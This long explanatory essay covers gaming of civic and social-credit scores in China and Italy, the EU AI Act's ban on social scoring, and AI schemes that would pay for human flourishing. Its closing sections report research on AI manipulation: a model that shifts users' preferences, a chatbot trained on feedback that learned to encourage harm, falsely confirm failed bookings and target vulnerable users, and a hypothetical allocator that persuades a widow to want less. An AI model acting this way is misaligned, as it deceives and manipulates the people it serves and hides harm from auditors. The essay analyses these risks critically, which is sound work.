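But the designers did try to prevent gaming. A city that submits false material loses 10 points a month for three months, which is a heavy penalty because Chen and Grossklags found that scores above 80 are already very good and scores above 90 are rare. Cities also lose points when wrongdoing by officials or businesses comes to light online, but not when they uncover or publish it themselves, which gives them a reason to be open. The rules alone can't show how much cities cheat, and a penalty for false material doesn't stop a city from reposting documents and holding empty events, because everything it submits is true.

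### Step counts and school tests

In the United States, people have faked exercise to get cheaper health insurance. Insurance Business' *Looking for a health insurance discount?* repeats a CBS report in which one person put a Fitbit, a wearable step counter, in a sock and recorded 11,000 steps by running it in a tumble dryer for an hour and a half. Other people used a power drill, and one dog logged 2,500 steps in a day. Fortune (2016) describes similar tricks in contests between Fitbit users, including a woman who gained 3,000 steps by attaching hers to a dog.

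When an insurance discount depends on a step count, the insurer loses money if customers fake their steps. In China, where the insurer Ping An and the payments company Ant Financial have rewarded steps with coupons or donations, students told Sixth Tone about tools that add 5,000 steps during a nap. Shine cites reports that sellers shipped more than 25,000 step-boosting gadgets in a month. These stories are good evidence that step counts are easy to fake, but they don't measure how many people cheat.

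School tests have a longer record. American schools have judged teachers by their pupils' results, and Kleinberg and Raghavan quote the education researcher Daniel Koretz's list of seven ways teachers respond. Three are what supporters of testing want: working more effectively, teaching more and working harder. Cheating is at the other extreme. Reallocation, alignment and coaching fall in between, and in these teachers fit their lessons more closely to the test.

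Much of the gaming of a civic score would probably fall into this middle range. A resident who gives only short lifts, or visits only the neighbours who live nearest, breaks no rule. An auditor looking for false claims would find none, even though the old man at the edge of town would still have no way to get to hospital.

A score can also discourage people from seeking help. Kleinberg and Raghavan cite Virginia Eubanks, who studied a tool for predicting which American children are at risk. The tool took into account a family's past use of public services, including food stamps, and Eubanks argues that this could lead parents to avoid those services. If a town's AI treated requests for help as a sign of low civic worth, the people who most needed help might not ask for it.

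### AI checks and AI forgeries

Chen and Grossklags think social credit is harder to game because the technology behind it has rigid and fairly transparent rules. But they relied on public documents, which are unlikely to mention a trade like the one in volunteer hours. Rigid rules can even help the sellers, because they know exactly what the record has to contain.

AI could still make cheating riskier. Officials check only a sample of records because checking takes time, but language models are cheap enough that a platform could probably have one read every entry. It could look for one phone that signs in to 20 accounts, or a student recorded at two events at once. If this raised the chance of catching the marathon buyer from one in 100 to one in three, the penalty needed to deter her would fall from 83,000 yuan to about 2,500.

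Chinese officials already use AI to find groups that pose as official bodies. Li (2026) reports in *打击冒用“全国”等字样命名 去年共取缔各类非法社会组织203个* ("203 illegal social organisations banned last year") that the Ministry of Civil Affairs made greater use of big data and AI for this in 2025. Local offices banned 203 illegal organisations, and another 660 disbanded. Li doesn't say how many of these AI helped to find. Finding them is also easier than finding bought volunteer hours, because a fake national association has to advertise its name, while a bought hour looks like any other.

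AI has also made evidence easier to forge. The June 2026 notice from the internet regulator and the Social Work Department, which launched a two-month campaign against the trade, lists AI-generated pictures among the ways people claim hours without serving. Lü describes organisations that sell a souvenir for about a dozen yuan, then accept a photo or an AI-generated picture as proof of service. Better software for spotting fake pictures would not stop these organisations, because the organisation that receives the picture is also selling the hours.

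In Kleinberg and Raghavan's terms, these tools let someone fake more points per hour. The imagined town relies on a typed report and a photo, and AI can now produce both in seconds. People's Daily Online wants schools to consider what students did and felt as well as their hours. That would be fairer to conscientious volunteers, but a chatbot can also write a moving account of a care home visit that never happened.

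Stand-ins, who volunteer under someone else's name, are even harder to detect, because the event and the photo may both be genuine and only the name false. Face recognition could catch many of them, but the town would have to collect facial data from everyone who wants to volunteer, which would probably put some people off.

An AI that checks every record will also flag some honest people. Suppose 500 of 10,000 records are false, and the AI flags 60% of the false ones and 3% of the honest ones. It would flag 300 false records and 285 honest ones, so nearly half the people under suspicion would have done what they said. A volunteer whom the council wrongly treats as a cheat may well stop volunteering.

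The council could instead use the AI to decide which neighbours to phone. Staff would make 585 calls instead of 10,000, and nobody would lose money just because the AI flagged them. The 2021 Chinese rules already let organisations judge the quality of the service using feedback from the people they helped. A phone call from the council is harder to forge than a photo, but a driver could still split the £20 with her passenger to get him to confirm a trip that never took place.

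## Schemes that only reward, and the European ban on social scoring

Suining and Meritown both rewarded and penalised residents. A council might expect fewer objections if it only rewarded people. The Chinese cities of Xiamen and Fuzhou introduced reward-only scores in 2018, and Bologna in Italy announced a similar scheme in 2022.

### Library books and shorter queues

Xiamen's score, named after the egret, and Fuzhou's, named after jasmine, both run from 0 to 1,000, and residents choose whether to sign up. A team writing for Digital Asia Hub, a research organisation, visited both cities in spring 2019 and interviewed the officials responsible for the scores.

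Residents could raise their scores by volunteering, giving blood, taking public transport, sorting their waste and paying social insurance on time. Teachers and doctors also scored higher because their jobs serve the public. The data came from public bodies (more than 630 in Fuzhou), not from shops or social media. Xiamen had adapted a formula that American credit agencies use. Neither city used machine learning, though both said they were working on it.

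The benefits of a good score were mostly conveniences. Xiamen's public library waived its deposit for people with good scores. Fuzhou took 20% off subway fares for residents with at least 686 points, and one district office there gave faster service to people with more than 683. Fuzhou, a city of 6.9 million, had 1.7 million registered users, and more than 64% of them had used a benefit at least once. Xiamen, with 4.1 million people, had only 210,059 users. About 53% of them had used a benefit, and half of that group had done so by borrowing library books.

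None of this shows that anyone behaved better. Several people in Fuzhou had a score only because they used the city's app to ride the subway, and in Xiamen the team met nobody outside the library who had heard of the city's score. The number of borrowers at one library grew by 370% after the score began, but scrapping the deposit for everyone might have had the same effect.

Digital Asia Hub describes the design as "all carrots no sticks". Residents lost 5 to 150 points for each of nearly 50 illegal acts, but neither city penalised anyone for a low score. Officials said they had no legal backing to do so.

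Losing a reward can still cost an offender money. The traffic offences on Fuzhou's list carried an average deduction of 62 points, so a commuter with 700 points would drop to 638 after an average deduction and lose her subway discount. If her journeys cost 200 yuan a month at full fare, she would pay 40 yuan a month more, on top of the ordinary fine.

A reward can also make things worse for people who have done nothing wrong. The manager at the district office said the wait in the fast line was often half as long as in the regular one. Suppose everyone used to wait 30 minutes, 40% of visitors now use the fast line, and the average wait stays the same because the office has no extra staff. At that ratio, the wait falls to about 19 minutes in the fast line but rises to about 37 in the regular one. The library's offer avoided this problem, unless the popular books ran out.

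### Bologna's "smart citizen wallet"

In March 2022 Bologna's city government announced an app that would give residents points for good conduct. According to the newspaper *Corriere di Bologna*, quoted in the Nexa mailing list's *Bologna* thread, residents would earn points for sorting rubbish, taking public transport, managing energy well, using the city's culture card and not getting fined by the municipal police. The city councillor in charge compared it to collecting points at a supermarket. The German weekly Jungle World reported that the city planned a pilot for that autumn and that residents would be able to spend their points only in the local economy.

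Points for avoiding fines work much like Fuzhou's deductions. A resident who parks badly pays the fine and also misses the points, so even this scheme would have added to the penalty for an offence.

On 8 June the Italian data protection authority announced that it was looking into the wallet and two other schemes. LabParlamento's *Cittadinanza a punti, altolà dal Garante privacy* ("Citizenship by points: the privacy authority calls a halt") reports that the authority feared a kind of "citizenship by points", in which profiling could damage people's rights, including those of vulnerable people. One of the other schemes, Project Pollicino, offered prizes from private sponsors to people who shared records of their movements for transport research. The authority asked which public and private bodies were involved, what legal basis they had for using the data and how the app worked. The third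 scheme, in the town of Fidenza, scored public-housing tenants on their conduct, and tenants could earn benefits or lose their homes as a result.

Joining the wallet or Project Pollicino was voluntary, but the legal scholar Citino (2022) argues in *Cittadinanza "a punti" e social scoring* that consent is not a sufficient legal basis and that a public authority can't treat a citizen as a customer. The councillor's supermarket comparison is weak for a related reason. A Bologna resident who dislikes the wallet can't choose another city council the way a shopper who dislikes a loyalty card can choose another shop.

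*Sul crinale tra data altruism e social scoring* ("On the ridge between data altruism and social scoring"; Vigorito, 2023) examines Project Pollicino in light of the EU's Data Governance Act. The Act defines "data altruism" as sharing data voluntarily for the general good, with no payment beyond the cost of sharing it. Under this definition, a cyclist who accepts a valuable prize for her travel records is not practising data altruism, even if she would have shared them for nothing.

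LabParlamento contrasts the Italian schemes with a Chinese system that ranks every citizen, but no such system exists. Fuzhou's score would have been a better comparison. Both LabParlamento and Citino describe an authority that was still asking questions, so the Bologna case is evidence of what worries a regulator about rewards, not of what the law forbids.

### What the European ban covers

The EU has since banned some social scoring in its AI Act. Kuo (2024), in *Social Credit System in China*, explains that the ban in the first draft, from April 2021, applied only to public authorities, and that the EU's Council and Parliament wanted to extend it to private companies. The final version covers both. The ban started on 2 February 2025, according to *Prohibited practices*, a page by the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur. Two days later, the European Commission published non-binding guidelines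 on how to interpret the ban.

The ban is in Article 5(1)(c). The European Commission's *EU Commission guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act* explain its elements, all of which have to be present:

- Evaluation over time. The AI system has to assess or classify people using data that covers "a certain period of time". Grading someone once, on one narrow matter, would not normally count.
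- Social behaviour or personal traits. The Commission interprets social behaviour broadly and gives volunteering as an example. Traits include ones that the system infers or predicts, such as how reliable someone is.
- A score. This can be a number, a ranking or a label.
- Bad treatment as a result. The score has to lead to "detrimental or unfavourable treatment", or be capable of doing so. The treatment also has to be either in a social context unrelated to where the data came from, or unjustified or disproportionate to what the person did.

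The ban applies only to AI systems. A clerk who adds up points from a printed list is not using one, so the ban would probably not cover a scheme like Meritown's. A council can't avoid the ban just by having an official approve the AI's scores, because the Commission considers that the AI need only play a sufficiently important role. Buying the scores from a contractor doesn't avoid the ban either.

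One of the Commission's examples is close to the invented town. A municipality uses AI to score how trustworthy its residents are, and withdraws public benefits from those who score badly. Residents' failings include volunteering too little, returning library books late and leaving rubbish out on the wrong day. The Commission considers this banned because losing benefits is out of proportion to the conduct.

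### Rewards under the ban

The ban does not mention rewards, but the European Commission writes that the ban may cover awards and preferential treatment, because favouring some people implies treating others less favourably. Its examples include employment programmes and priority for housing.

This follows from how the Commission defines the terms. "Detrimental" treatment has to harm someone, but treatment is "unfavourable" if a person merely does worse than others because of a score. On that definition, any reward that goes only to high scorers is unfavourable to everyone else. Whether a reward scheme is legal then depends on whether the reward is related to the conduct, and whether the difference in treatment is justified and proportionate.

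The definition also makes the ban harder to evade. Suppose a council pays every resident €800 a month and adds €400 for good conduct. It could instead pay €1,200 and deduct €400 for bad conduct, and everyone would receive the same amount. If the law banned only penalties, the council could avoid the ban by describing the scheme the first way. But the definition compares residents with each other, so the result is the same under both descriptions. Whether people would feel equally free under both is a separate question, which philosophers discuss as the difference between offers and threats.

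Some rewards are clearly allowed. The Commission's example is an online shop that uses AI to score its customers and offers faster refunds to those who buy a lot and return little. The data and the reward both concern shopping there, and other customers can still use the standard returns process. As a rough test of its own scheme, a council could ask whether people who earn no reward still get what they would have had without the scheme. In the Fuzhou office with no extra staff, those people would get less than they would have had without it.

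### A bus discount for recycling

Suppose a town in the EU uses an AI system to check photos of sorted rubbish. The system scores each household over a year, and those with high scores pay 50 cents less than others for a bus ticket.

This meets the first three elements of the ban. Whether recycling and bus travel are related contexts is debatable. The council could call them two parts of one environmental policy, but a passenger could reply that her bins have nothing to do with her bus fare. A discount on the waste charge would be safer. Still, the scheme would probably be lawful, because 50 cents is a modest gap and, if the ordinary fare stays the same, the scheme looks more like the online shop than like the municipality that withdraws benefits.

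The answer could change if the bus company has to collect the same total revenue as before. Suppose the fare used to be €2 for everyone, and that people make as many journeys as they did then. To pay for the discount, the company has to raise the ordinary fare:

| Share of passengers with the discount | Fare with the discount | Fare without it |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | €1.55 | €2.05 |
| 50% | €1.75 | €2.25 |
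| 90% | €1.95 | €2.45 |

Passengers who get the discount always pay 50 cents less than those who don't. When one passenger in ten gets it, those passengers pay 45 cents less than the old fare and the rest pay 5 cents more. When nine in ten get it, they save only 5 cents, and the few who don't recycle pay 45 cents more. The council is then in effect fining people for not recycling, although it still advertises a discount.

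Popular reward schemes can move in this direction without anyone intending it. In Fuzhou, the average score was already roughly high enough to qualify for benefits. The Commission does not say how many people must receive a reward before withholding it becomes a penalty. The table suggests that no single threshold would work, because the loss to people who miss out grows steadily as more people receive the reward.

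### Housing priority for volunteers

In the second scheme, an AI system scores residents' volunteering, and those with the highest scores move to the front of the queue for public housing. This scheme is much more likely to be illegal. The Commission gives housing priority as an example of where favouring some people can amount to unfavourable treatment of others, and volunteering at a food bank has no obvious connection with needing a home.

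There are only so many flats, so giving some to volunteers makes other people wait longer. If 50 become free each year, a woman who is 300th on the list can expect to wait six years. If 20 of those go each year to volunteers from further down the list, only 30 are left for the people ahead of her, and she waits ten years. She may be unable to volunteer because she works nights or looks after a disabled child, which could be why she needs the flat. The prospect of a flat would also encourage people to buy volunteer hours.

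Fidenza's scheme raises a different legal problem, which is whether the penalty is proportionate. If a town scored tenants only on how they treated their building, the data and the consequence would both concern housing. But evicting a family for minor misconduct could still be disproportionate, and the ban applies if a penalty is either disproportionate or imposed in a context unrelated to the data.

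A council could keep AI out of the volunteering scheme by having clerks count the hours. That would probably take the scheme outside the ban, but the woman would still wait ten years.

### A top-up to basic income

The last scheme pays everyone a basic income, and an AI system sets a monthly top-up according to how well each person behaves. The system uses information about volunteering, family life, debts and anything else it can find. This scheme seems closest to what the ban was meant to prevent, because it combines conduct from many parts of life into one judgement that affects nearly everything a person can afford.

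A scheme can fall under the ban just by refusing someone a benefit, so the council may not be able to defend the top-up as a bonus that nobody has a right to. The European Commission also gives the example of a labour agency that uses AI to decide which unemployed people should get help finding work, partly on the basis of marital status and addiction. The Commission treats this practice as banned, although the agency's clients lose nothing they already had.

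The refusal is more serious when people depend on the top-up. If 95% of residents get an extra €400 a month, landlords may raise rents to match. The remaining 5% would then have to pay those rents out of the basic income alone, so the top-up would no longer be an extra for them, even if the council calls it one.

A fixed budget can also reduce someone's payment when their behaviour has not changed. Suppose 10,000 residents share €2 million a month in proportion to their scores. If everyone has 100 points, each person gets €200. If everyone except one woman then raises their score to 125, her payment falls to €160, and the council would struggle to justify the cut by her conduct. It could avoid this by fixing the price of a point, as the invented town does, but the scheme might then cost more in years when scores are high.

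Paying for separate acts is easier to defend than any of this. If the AI checks one hospital lift and the council pays €20 for it, the system has assessed a trip rather than a person. But the Commission warns against attempts to avoid the time requirement, and a council that stored every trip and used the history to set each driver's rate would be evaluating people over time. The version most at risk under the ban is the one that saves money by paying only reluctant residents, because it uses people's records to pay the generous ones less. Under the guidelines, the council would have to show that any unfavourable treatment is justified and proportionate, and saving money would not be a good enough reason.

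A scheme can pass this test and still be illegal. Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* points out that an AI system outside the ban may break other laws, such as the GDPR, the EU's general law on personal data. The Italian authority was asking Bologna about its use of personal data more than two years before the ban took effect.

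## Proposals to let AI pay for human flourishing

The Chinese and European schemes paid for acts, or for scores based on acts. Two other proposals would pay for a result, an improvement in a person's life. In one, an AI system would pay the organisers of dinners, outings and other services. The other would pay individuals for working on themselves. Nobody is known to have run either in full.

### A language model with $20,000 to spend

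The Meaning Alignment Institute asked funders for $185,000 to build and test a language model that would spend money on whatever a group of people found most meaningful. The model would begin with groups of 12 to 20, ask them what was missing from their lives, and suggest things they could do together. In a larger trial with 200 people, it would also have $20,000 to spend, or $100 a person. The institute planned to compare the results with what the participants got from their ordinary spending.

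*Market Intermediaries*, a June 2025 post by the Meaning Alignment Institute, gives the idea a new name and argues that companies charge for what is easy to count, such as hours or subscriptions, because checking whether a customer's life has improved would cost too much. An app that charges by the month earns more from a lonely customer who stays than from one who finds friends and leaves.

Some industries already pay for results. Airlines have maintenance contracts in which payment depends on whether the aircraft can fly on schedule, and some health insurers pay hospitals according to how healthy the patients are. Such contracts work where people can measure the result, checking it is cheap, and neither side knows much more than the other. The institute thinks AI could create these conditions elsewhere by making interviews cheap.

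A *market intermediary* is an AI agent that makes contracts of this kind for many customers at once. The institute explains its five parts with the example of car repair:

1. The assessor finds out what customers want, such as a car that lasts rather than one that looks good. Later it uses interviews or performance data to check whether they got it.
2. The bundler groups customers with similar needs and finds garages that suit them.
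3. The contract builder sets a lowest and a highest price. The result decides where the payment falls between them.
4. The central mechanism assigns each group of customers to a garage, based on the garage's bid, its confidence and its past results.
5. Working capital financing provides loans or insurance, because garages may have to wait months to learn what they have earned.

The gap between the two prices helps to identify good garages. Suppose one contract pays $500 if the car runs well for two years and $200 if it doesn't, while another pays $380 or $320 in the same cases. A garage whose repairs last 80% of the time can expect $440 from the first contract and $368 from the second. A garage whose repairs last 30% of the time can expect $290 and $338. The better garage therefore earns more by choosing the first contract, and the worse one by choosing the second, so their choices show how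 good they are. But a garage that bribes customers to say their cars run well would also choose the first.

The institute chose people's social lives for its trial. The AI would ask participants when they felt fulfilled and when they didn't, match them with events and outings, and pay the organisers and venues.

The intermediary would therefore pay people for supplying services, not for being good. A woman who cooks for a sick neighbour would earn nothing, while the organiser of a supper club would earn more if the guests found the evening meaningful. Any crowding out would affect the organisers, some of whom may have run such evenings because they loved doing it. The institute's long-term aim is a little closer to paying for goodness. The institute imagines a "meaning economy" in which people no longer divide into producers and consumers, and prices depend on how meaningful an activity is.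 There, a guest who kept a lonely man company at the supper club might be paid too.

### Defences against cheating

The institute names bribed reviews as one of the problems its assessor has to solve. It also gives reasons to expect intermediaries to stay honest. They would be audited non-profits, several would compete in each market, outsiders could inspect how they assess results, and their only business would be measuring results and passing on payments.

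These safeguards mostly deal with dishonest intermediaries and do less about dishonest customers. A reader commenting on the Meaning Alignment Institute's post asked whether customers could complain falsely to get their money back, and suggested charging them the same whatever they report. The reader also doubted that honest reports would be accurate, citing a study in which software developers thought AI had sped up their work when it had slowed them down. A third worry was that intermediaries would find it hard to replace a bad measure, because suppliers who did well under it could threaten to leave, and customers used to those suppliers might follow them.

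In The Jim Rutt Show's *Transcript of EP 325*, the host asks Joe Edelman, a co-founder of the institute, a similar question about what happens when AI agents lie to get a better deal. Edelman agrees that the system would need ways to authenticate claims and vouch for people, but says that many others are working on these, so the institute concentrates on deals that benefit both sides. That is reasonable for a small research group, but a town could not leave the problem to others because it would have to deal with liars from the first month.

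The Meaning Alignment Institute acknowledged in its funding proposal that a trial with 200 people might contain no one who set out to exploit the system. In that case, the trial could succeed and the idea could still fail at a larger scale.

No results from the trial appear to be public. In August 2025 the Meaning Alignment Institute's *Looking for testers for a Social App* sought testers for an app that suggests small activities for pairs of friends. The contracting system was to follow once the app worked well. In spring 2026 the institute's list of posts still included no report on the trial. *Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2025) lists market intermediaries among a family of approaches that it describes as still mostly theoretical.

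### Credits for self-improvement

Sean Sweeney's *Proposal for a Form of Conditional Supplemental Income (CSI)* would pay individuals directly, on top of a basic income, once AI does almost all work. People could earn credits to get more of the few things that would still be scarce, such as antiques, the biggest natural diamonds and remote getaways near real mountains.

People could earn credits for courses on emotional intelligence, fitness goals, fasting, farming, survival skills, and spending time with others without drink or drugs. Sweeney chose these activities because he thinks raising a person's self-esteem is the most reliable way to improve their life, and that this takes effort no machine can make for them. Whoever controls the production of goods would provide the credits, which could be companies, governments or AI systems.

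Very few of the activities on the list help other people. Someone could earn credits for fasting, dancing and mathematics without helping anybody. The scheme is more like the gym programme that paid members to exercise than the town that pays for lifts to hospital.

Sweeney predicts the reverse of crowding out. He expects people who start for the credits to feel better about themselves, lose interest in rare possessions, and carry on for the sake of the activity. He offers no evidence for this, and Edward Deci's puzzle experiments suggest the opposite. But Deci's students already enjoyed the puzzles, while the credits are partly for people who would otherwise not start. The prediction isn't absurd, since some Italian blood donors kept giving more often after they lost their paid day off. Researchers could test it by paying people for a year to take up a new skill and counting how many were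 still practising a year later.

Checking the claims would be hard. A course provider can certify attendance, although Chinese students have bought certificates of volunteering for a few yuan. Perhaps only a man's family could confirm that he loses his temper less easily. An AI system would have to ask the man himself, and he would know which answer earned credits. In the institute's plan, at least, the person who answers the questions does not receive the money.

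One reader welcomed the proposal as a bit of paternalism that would pay our short-term selves to do what is good for our long-term selves. Sweeney replied that his specific examples were meant to make the idea concrete, and that he expected AI systems to optimise it someday. Those systems would need a numerical target to do so.

### Measuring how well a life is going

Tyler VanderWeele, who directs Harvard's Human Flourishing Program, defines flourishing as a state in which all aspects of a person's life are good. His survey, Secure Flourish, covers six domains. Hilliard, Jagadeesh and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Alignment with Human Flourishing*, describe what it asks:

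| Domain | What people report |
|---|---|
| Happiness and life satisfaction | How satisfied they are with life as a whole, and how happy they usually feel |
| Health | How good their physical and mental health is |
| Meaning and purpose | Whether they understand their purpose in life, and whether what they do is worthwhile |
| Character and virtue | Whether they act to promote good in all circumstances, and can give up some happiness now for more later |
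| Close relationships | Whether they are content with their relationships, and whether these are as satisfying as they would want |
| Financial stability | How much they worry about monthly expenses, and about safety, food or housing |

VanderWeele treats the first five domains as good in themselves and the sixth as a way to sustain them. An international study that builds on his work is following about 200,000 people in 22 countries.

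Researchers designed the survey for people who have no reason to lie. If a town based payments on residents' answers to the character questions, it would be paying them to say they were good.

In *Optimising for Flourishing*, Ruan, Teubner and Bremen (2026) propose to judge AI systems, companies and policies by their effect on flourishing. They would supplement surveys, which are slow and expensive, with existing records of things like sick leave, household debt and membership of community groups. Their domains are physical, emotional, financial, relational, spiritual and planetary well-being. Character no longer has its own domain, and moral orientation comes under spiritual well-being.

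Records can be as ambiguous as answers. Ruan and colleagues warn that increased use of sick leave or support services may mean that people are worse off or that they have better access to help. They also suggest volunteering as an indicator of relational well-being, but this indicator would rise if more people bought volunteer hours.

To get one number, they give each domain a weight, with the weights adding up to 1:

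flourishing = *w*₁ × physical + *w*₂ × emotional + *w*₃ × financial + *w*₄ × relational + *w*₅ × spiritual + *w*₆ × planetary

They then define the *return on flourishing* of a project:

return on flourishing = (flourishing afterwards − flourishing before) ÷ resources spent

Flourishing can rise for reasons unrelated to a project, just as most of the Swedes in the vaccine trial would have got vaccinated without payment. Ruan and colleagues want to compare each project with what would have happened without it, but the formula only compares flourishing before and after. Dividing by the cost also favours small, cheap improvements. A £5 phone call that raises someone's score by 0.1 has a higher return than a £1,000 wheelchair ramp that raises it by 3.

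The paper also includes a formula for an AI system's goal, which adds flourishing to profit or output and gives flourishing more weight as AI makes goods abundant. But Ruan and colleagues write that their measure is not ready to use as a reward function, that nobody has validated it in a field trial, and that the public still needs to agree on the weights. The formula is consistent with these caveats only if field trials come before its use, as they recommend.

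### Three residents with the same score

Suppose three residents rate each of VanderWeele's domains from 0 to 10, and a town gives all six the same weight:

| | Happiness | Health | Meaning | Character | Relationships | Money | Average | Geometric mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6.0 | 6.0 |
| Ben | 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 | 2 | 2 | 6.0 | 5.0 |
| Cath | 7 | 1 | 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 | 6.0 | 5.1 |

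Ben is poor and has hardly any friends, and Cath is seriously ill, but an allocator that uses only the averages would treat all three alike.

The last column is the geometric mean of the six numbers (the sixth root of their product), so one very low number pulls down the total. Hilliard and colleagues use a geometric mean to score how well language models' answers support flourishing, so that good advice in other domains can't make up for harmful advice in one. The totals show that something is wrong in Ben's and Cath's lives, but they are almost equal, so the allocator still couldn't tell which of the two needed a doctor.

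An allocator rewarded for raising the average would start with the scores that cost least to raise. If £50 of concert tickets adds a point to Ben's happiness and a £500 befriending scheme adds a point to his relationships, it would buy the tickets. Under the geometric mean, the point for relationships raises his overall score about three and a half times as much as the point for happiness. But the tickets cost a tenth as much, so the allocator would still buy them rather than fund the befriending scheme.

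Ruan and colleagues would keep the separate numbers and add conditions that no total can override. A project has to produce a positive return, keep every important domain above an agreed minimum and avoid unacceptable losses for any group. The result also has to hold up under different weights and measures, and no feasible alternative should do better. In their example, an imaginary company's output rises by 15% after it introduces AI, but its workers lose autonomy, financial security and meaning. The company would have to redesign the project even if the total were good.

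A minimum of 4 for relationships would make the allocator deal with Ben's loneliness before it bought more tickets. It could do so by finding him friends or by persuading him that he didn't need any.

### Two policies that earn the same score

One question in Secure Flourish asks whether people's relationships are as satisfying as they would want them to be. Someone can answer yes either because she has good friends or because she no longer hopes for them.

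Suppose a widow sees friends one evening a week but would like four. She rates her social life out of 10 and takes off two points for each evening she is short, so she gives it a 4. The town's allocator receives a reward whenever her rating goes up, and it can try two policies. The first pays for taxis and a supper club, and she then sees friends three evenings a week. The second has a friendly chatbot tell her, over several months, that an evening or two is plenty at her age, and she comes to want only two.

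| | Before | Taxis and supper club | Persuasion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evenings she has | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| Evenings she wants | 4 | 4 | 2 |
| Rating she reports | 4 | 8 | 8 |
| Rating by her original wishes | 4 | 8 | 4 |
| Rating by her lowered wishes | 8 | 10 | 8 |
| Monthly cost | – | £60 | £1 |

An allocator that learns only from her reports gets the same reward for both policies. If it aims for the most flourishing for its money, it will choose persuasion, which produces the same four-point gain at a sixtieth of the cost.

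Persuasion did not improve her life by the standard of her original wishes. It did not improve her life by her lowered wishes either, because by that standard her life was already worth an 8 before the chatbot said anything. The supper club improves her life by either standard.

The allocator could also change what she reports without changing how she feels. If she learned that low ratings might close the supper club, she could report an 8 after a miserable evening to protect the organiser.

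Lower expectations aren't always a loss. People who live well with an illness have often given up some hopes, perhaps with the help of a good friend or therapist. But the ratings alone don't show whether a person has come to terms with her life or an AI system has persuaded her to want less.

### From a model to an experiment

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) studies this problem with a mathematical model in which each action by an AI can change both the world and the way a person judges it. In one example, Bob doesn't want to see conspiracy theories, but he would come to want them if he saw one. The AI loses 100 points for showing him the first one, because he hates it, and gains 100 points for each later one, because by then he has changed. It breaks even after two steps and is 100 points ahead after three, so if it plans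 at least three steps ahead, its best policy is to turn Bob into a conspiracy theorist.

Carroll and colleagues prove a general version for a person who can change once and can't change back. An AI that maximises satisfaction at each moment will make the change if it plans far enough ahead and can earn a higher long-run average reward from the changed person. Shorter planning removes some of these incentives but creates others. For example, an AI that looks only one step ahead will use clickbait because it ignores the trust it loses later.

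Judging everything by a person's original wishes would protect Bob, but it can serve other people badly. In a case adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man called Derek longs to be a poet. An AI that serves only this original wish will encourage him to become one, even after he finds that he hates the life. Carroll and colleagues compared eight possible goals for an AI whose users' wishes can change. Each goal either encouraged influence that people might not want or made the AI so cautious that it often did nothing.

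These examples are theoretical. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) tested whether a real language model would learn to manipulate people. The experiment used Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that its developer had already trained to behave safely. Other language models played the users and gave each reply a thumbs up or a thumbs down. After each round, the researchers trained the model to produce more of what the simulated users had liked.

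Within a few rounds, the chatbot learned to encourage users who felt like taking drugs or stealing, if they rewarded encouragement. When a ticket booking failed, it told the customer that the booking had succeeded. In a further test, only 2% of users rewarded harmful encouragement. The chatbot learned to recognise them from their background descriptions and gave everyone else sensible advice. In a trial of 200 people, 2% would be four people. If an allocator manipulated them into raising their ratings from 4 to 8, the group's average would rise by only 0.08, which is too little for anyone looking at the average to notice.

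The researchers tried two remedies. They mixed ordinary safety data into each round of training, up to three-quarters of the total. This did little to change the harmful behaviour but improved the chatbot's results on standard safety tests. They also had a second model remove harmful conversations from the training data. This stopped the chatbot from lying about bookings, but the chatbot began talking customers out of making them.

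When the chatbot wrote out its reasoning, it almost always justified harmful advice by appealing to the user's well-being. The records of an allocator that had learned to manipulate people could likewise be full of sincere-sounding remarks about their flourishing. Auditors would also face the problem that written reasoning may not reflect what actually produced the output.

Williams and colleagues used only simulated users and designed some of them to be easy to exploit, so the experiment shows that this kind of training can teach manipulation, but not how often it would do so among real people. The institute's plan also doesn't specify that its AI would learn from participants' reports, and without such learning the risk is much smaller. The risk would return if the supplier were an AI company. Edelman suggested in the interview that an intermediary could bundle 10,000 people who use the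 chatbot Claude for personal growth, and pay its developer, Anthropic, more if they grew. A developer could earn that money by making its chatbot a better teacher, or by training it to convince people that they had grown.

### Later evidence on changing wishes

Ruan and colleagues describe a 2026 trial in which Ibrahim and colleagues assigned users to more or less flattering chatbots for three weeks. People with the more flattering chatbots became less satisfied with meeting others in person and were more likely to return to the chatbot. Cheng and colleagues, in a 2026 study in *Science*, found that flattering AI reduced people's prosocial intentions and made them more dependent on it.

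The three-week trial is also a reason to measure several domains. A score based on how often people came back would have gone up, while a survey about relationships could have detected the loss.

Influence can build up without anyone planning it. *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (2026) points out that people choose what to look at partly based on what they have seen before, so a repeated choice is not good evidence of a fixed preference. If an allocator funds quiz nights and residents keep asking for more, they may love quizzes or may just be used to them. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) warns that a system could gradually shift what people want towards its own goals and then appear to be giving them what they asked for, which it calls "preference laundering". This warning is an argument about what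 could happen rather than a finding.

### Audits, rivals and limits on influence

An auditor could catch the persuasion policy by counting the widow's evenings with friends, which stayed at one a week. Ruan and colleagues recommend this kind of check, which pairs survey answers with records of behaviour. This check works less well when the benefit is hard to count, since three dull evenings look the same in the records as three good ones. The town could also have people with no stake in the scores conduct the interviews, so the system spending the money can't influence the answers as it collects them.

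Auditors would still need to read the allocator's conversations with residents. Williams and colleagues found that language models were good at spotting obvious harm but could miss subtle steering, and that general tests could miss behaviour aimed at a few users. A proper audit would therefore expose private conversations, perhaps including those of the most vulnerable residents.

Competition between intermediaries helps when customers can tell that something has gone wrong. A driver whose car breaks down again will try another intermediary, but the widow has no reason to leave because she now thinks two evenings a week would be enough. If intermediaries compete on reported satisfaction, the one best at lowering expectations could win customers from the others.

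Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues (2026), in *Positive Alignment*, give a better reason for having several centres of oversight: no single institution would then decide what a good life is. They think AI should help people flourish, but warn against treating well-being as a single objective to maximise. They also want individuals and communities to choose the goals that an AI pursues for them, and distinguish guidance a person has agreed to from goals that experts impose.

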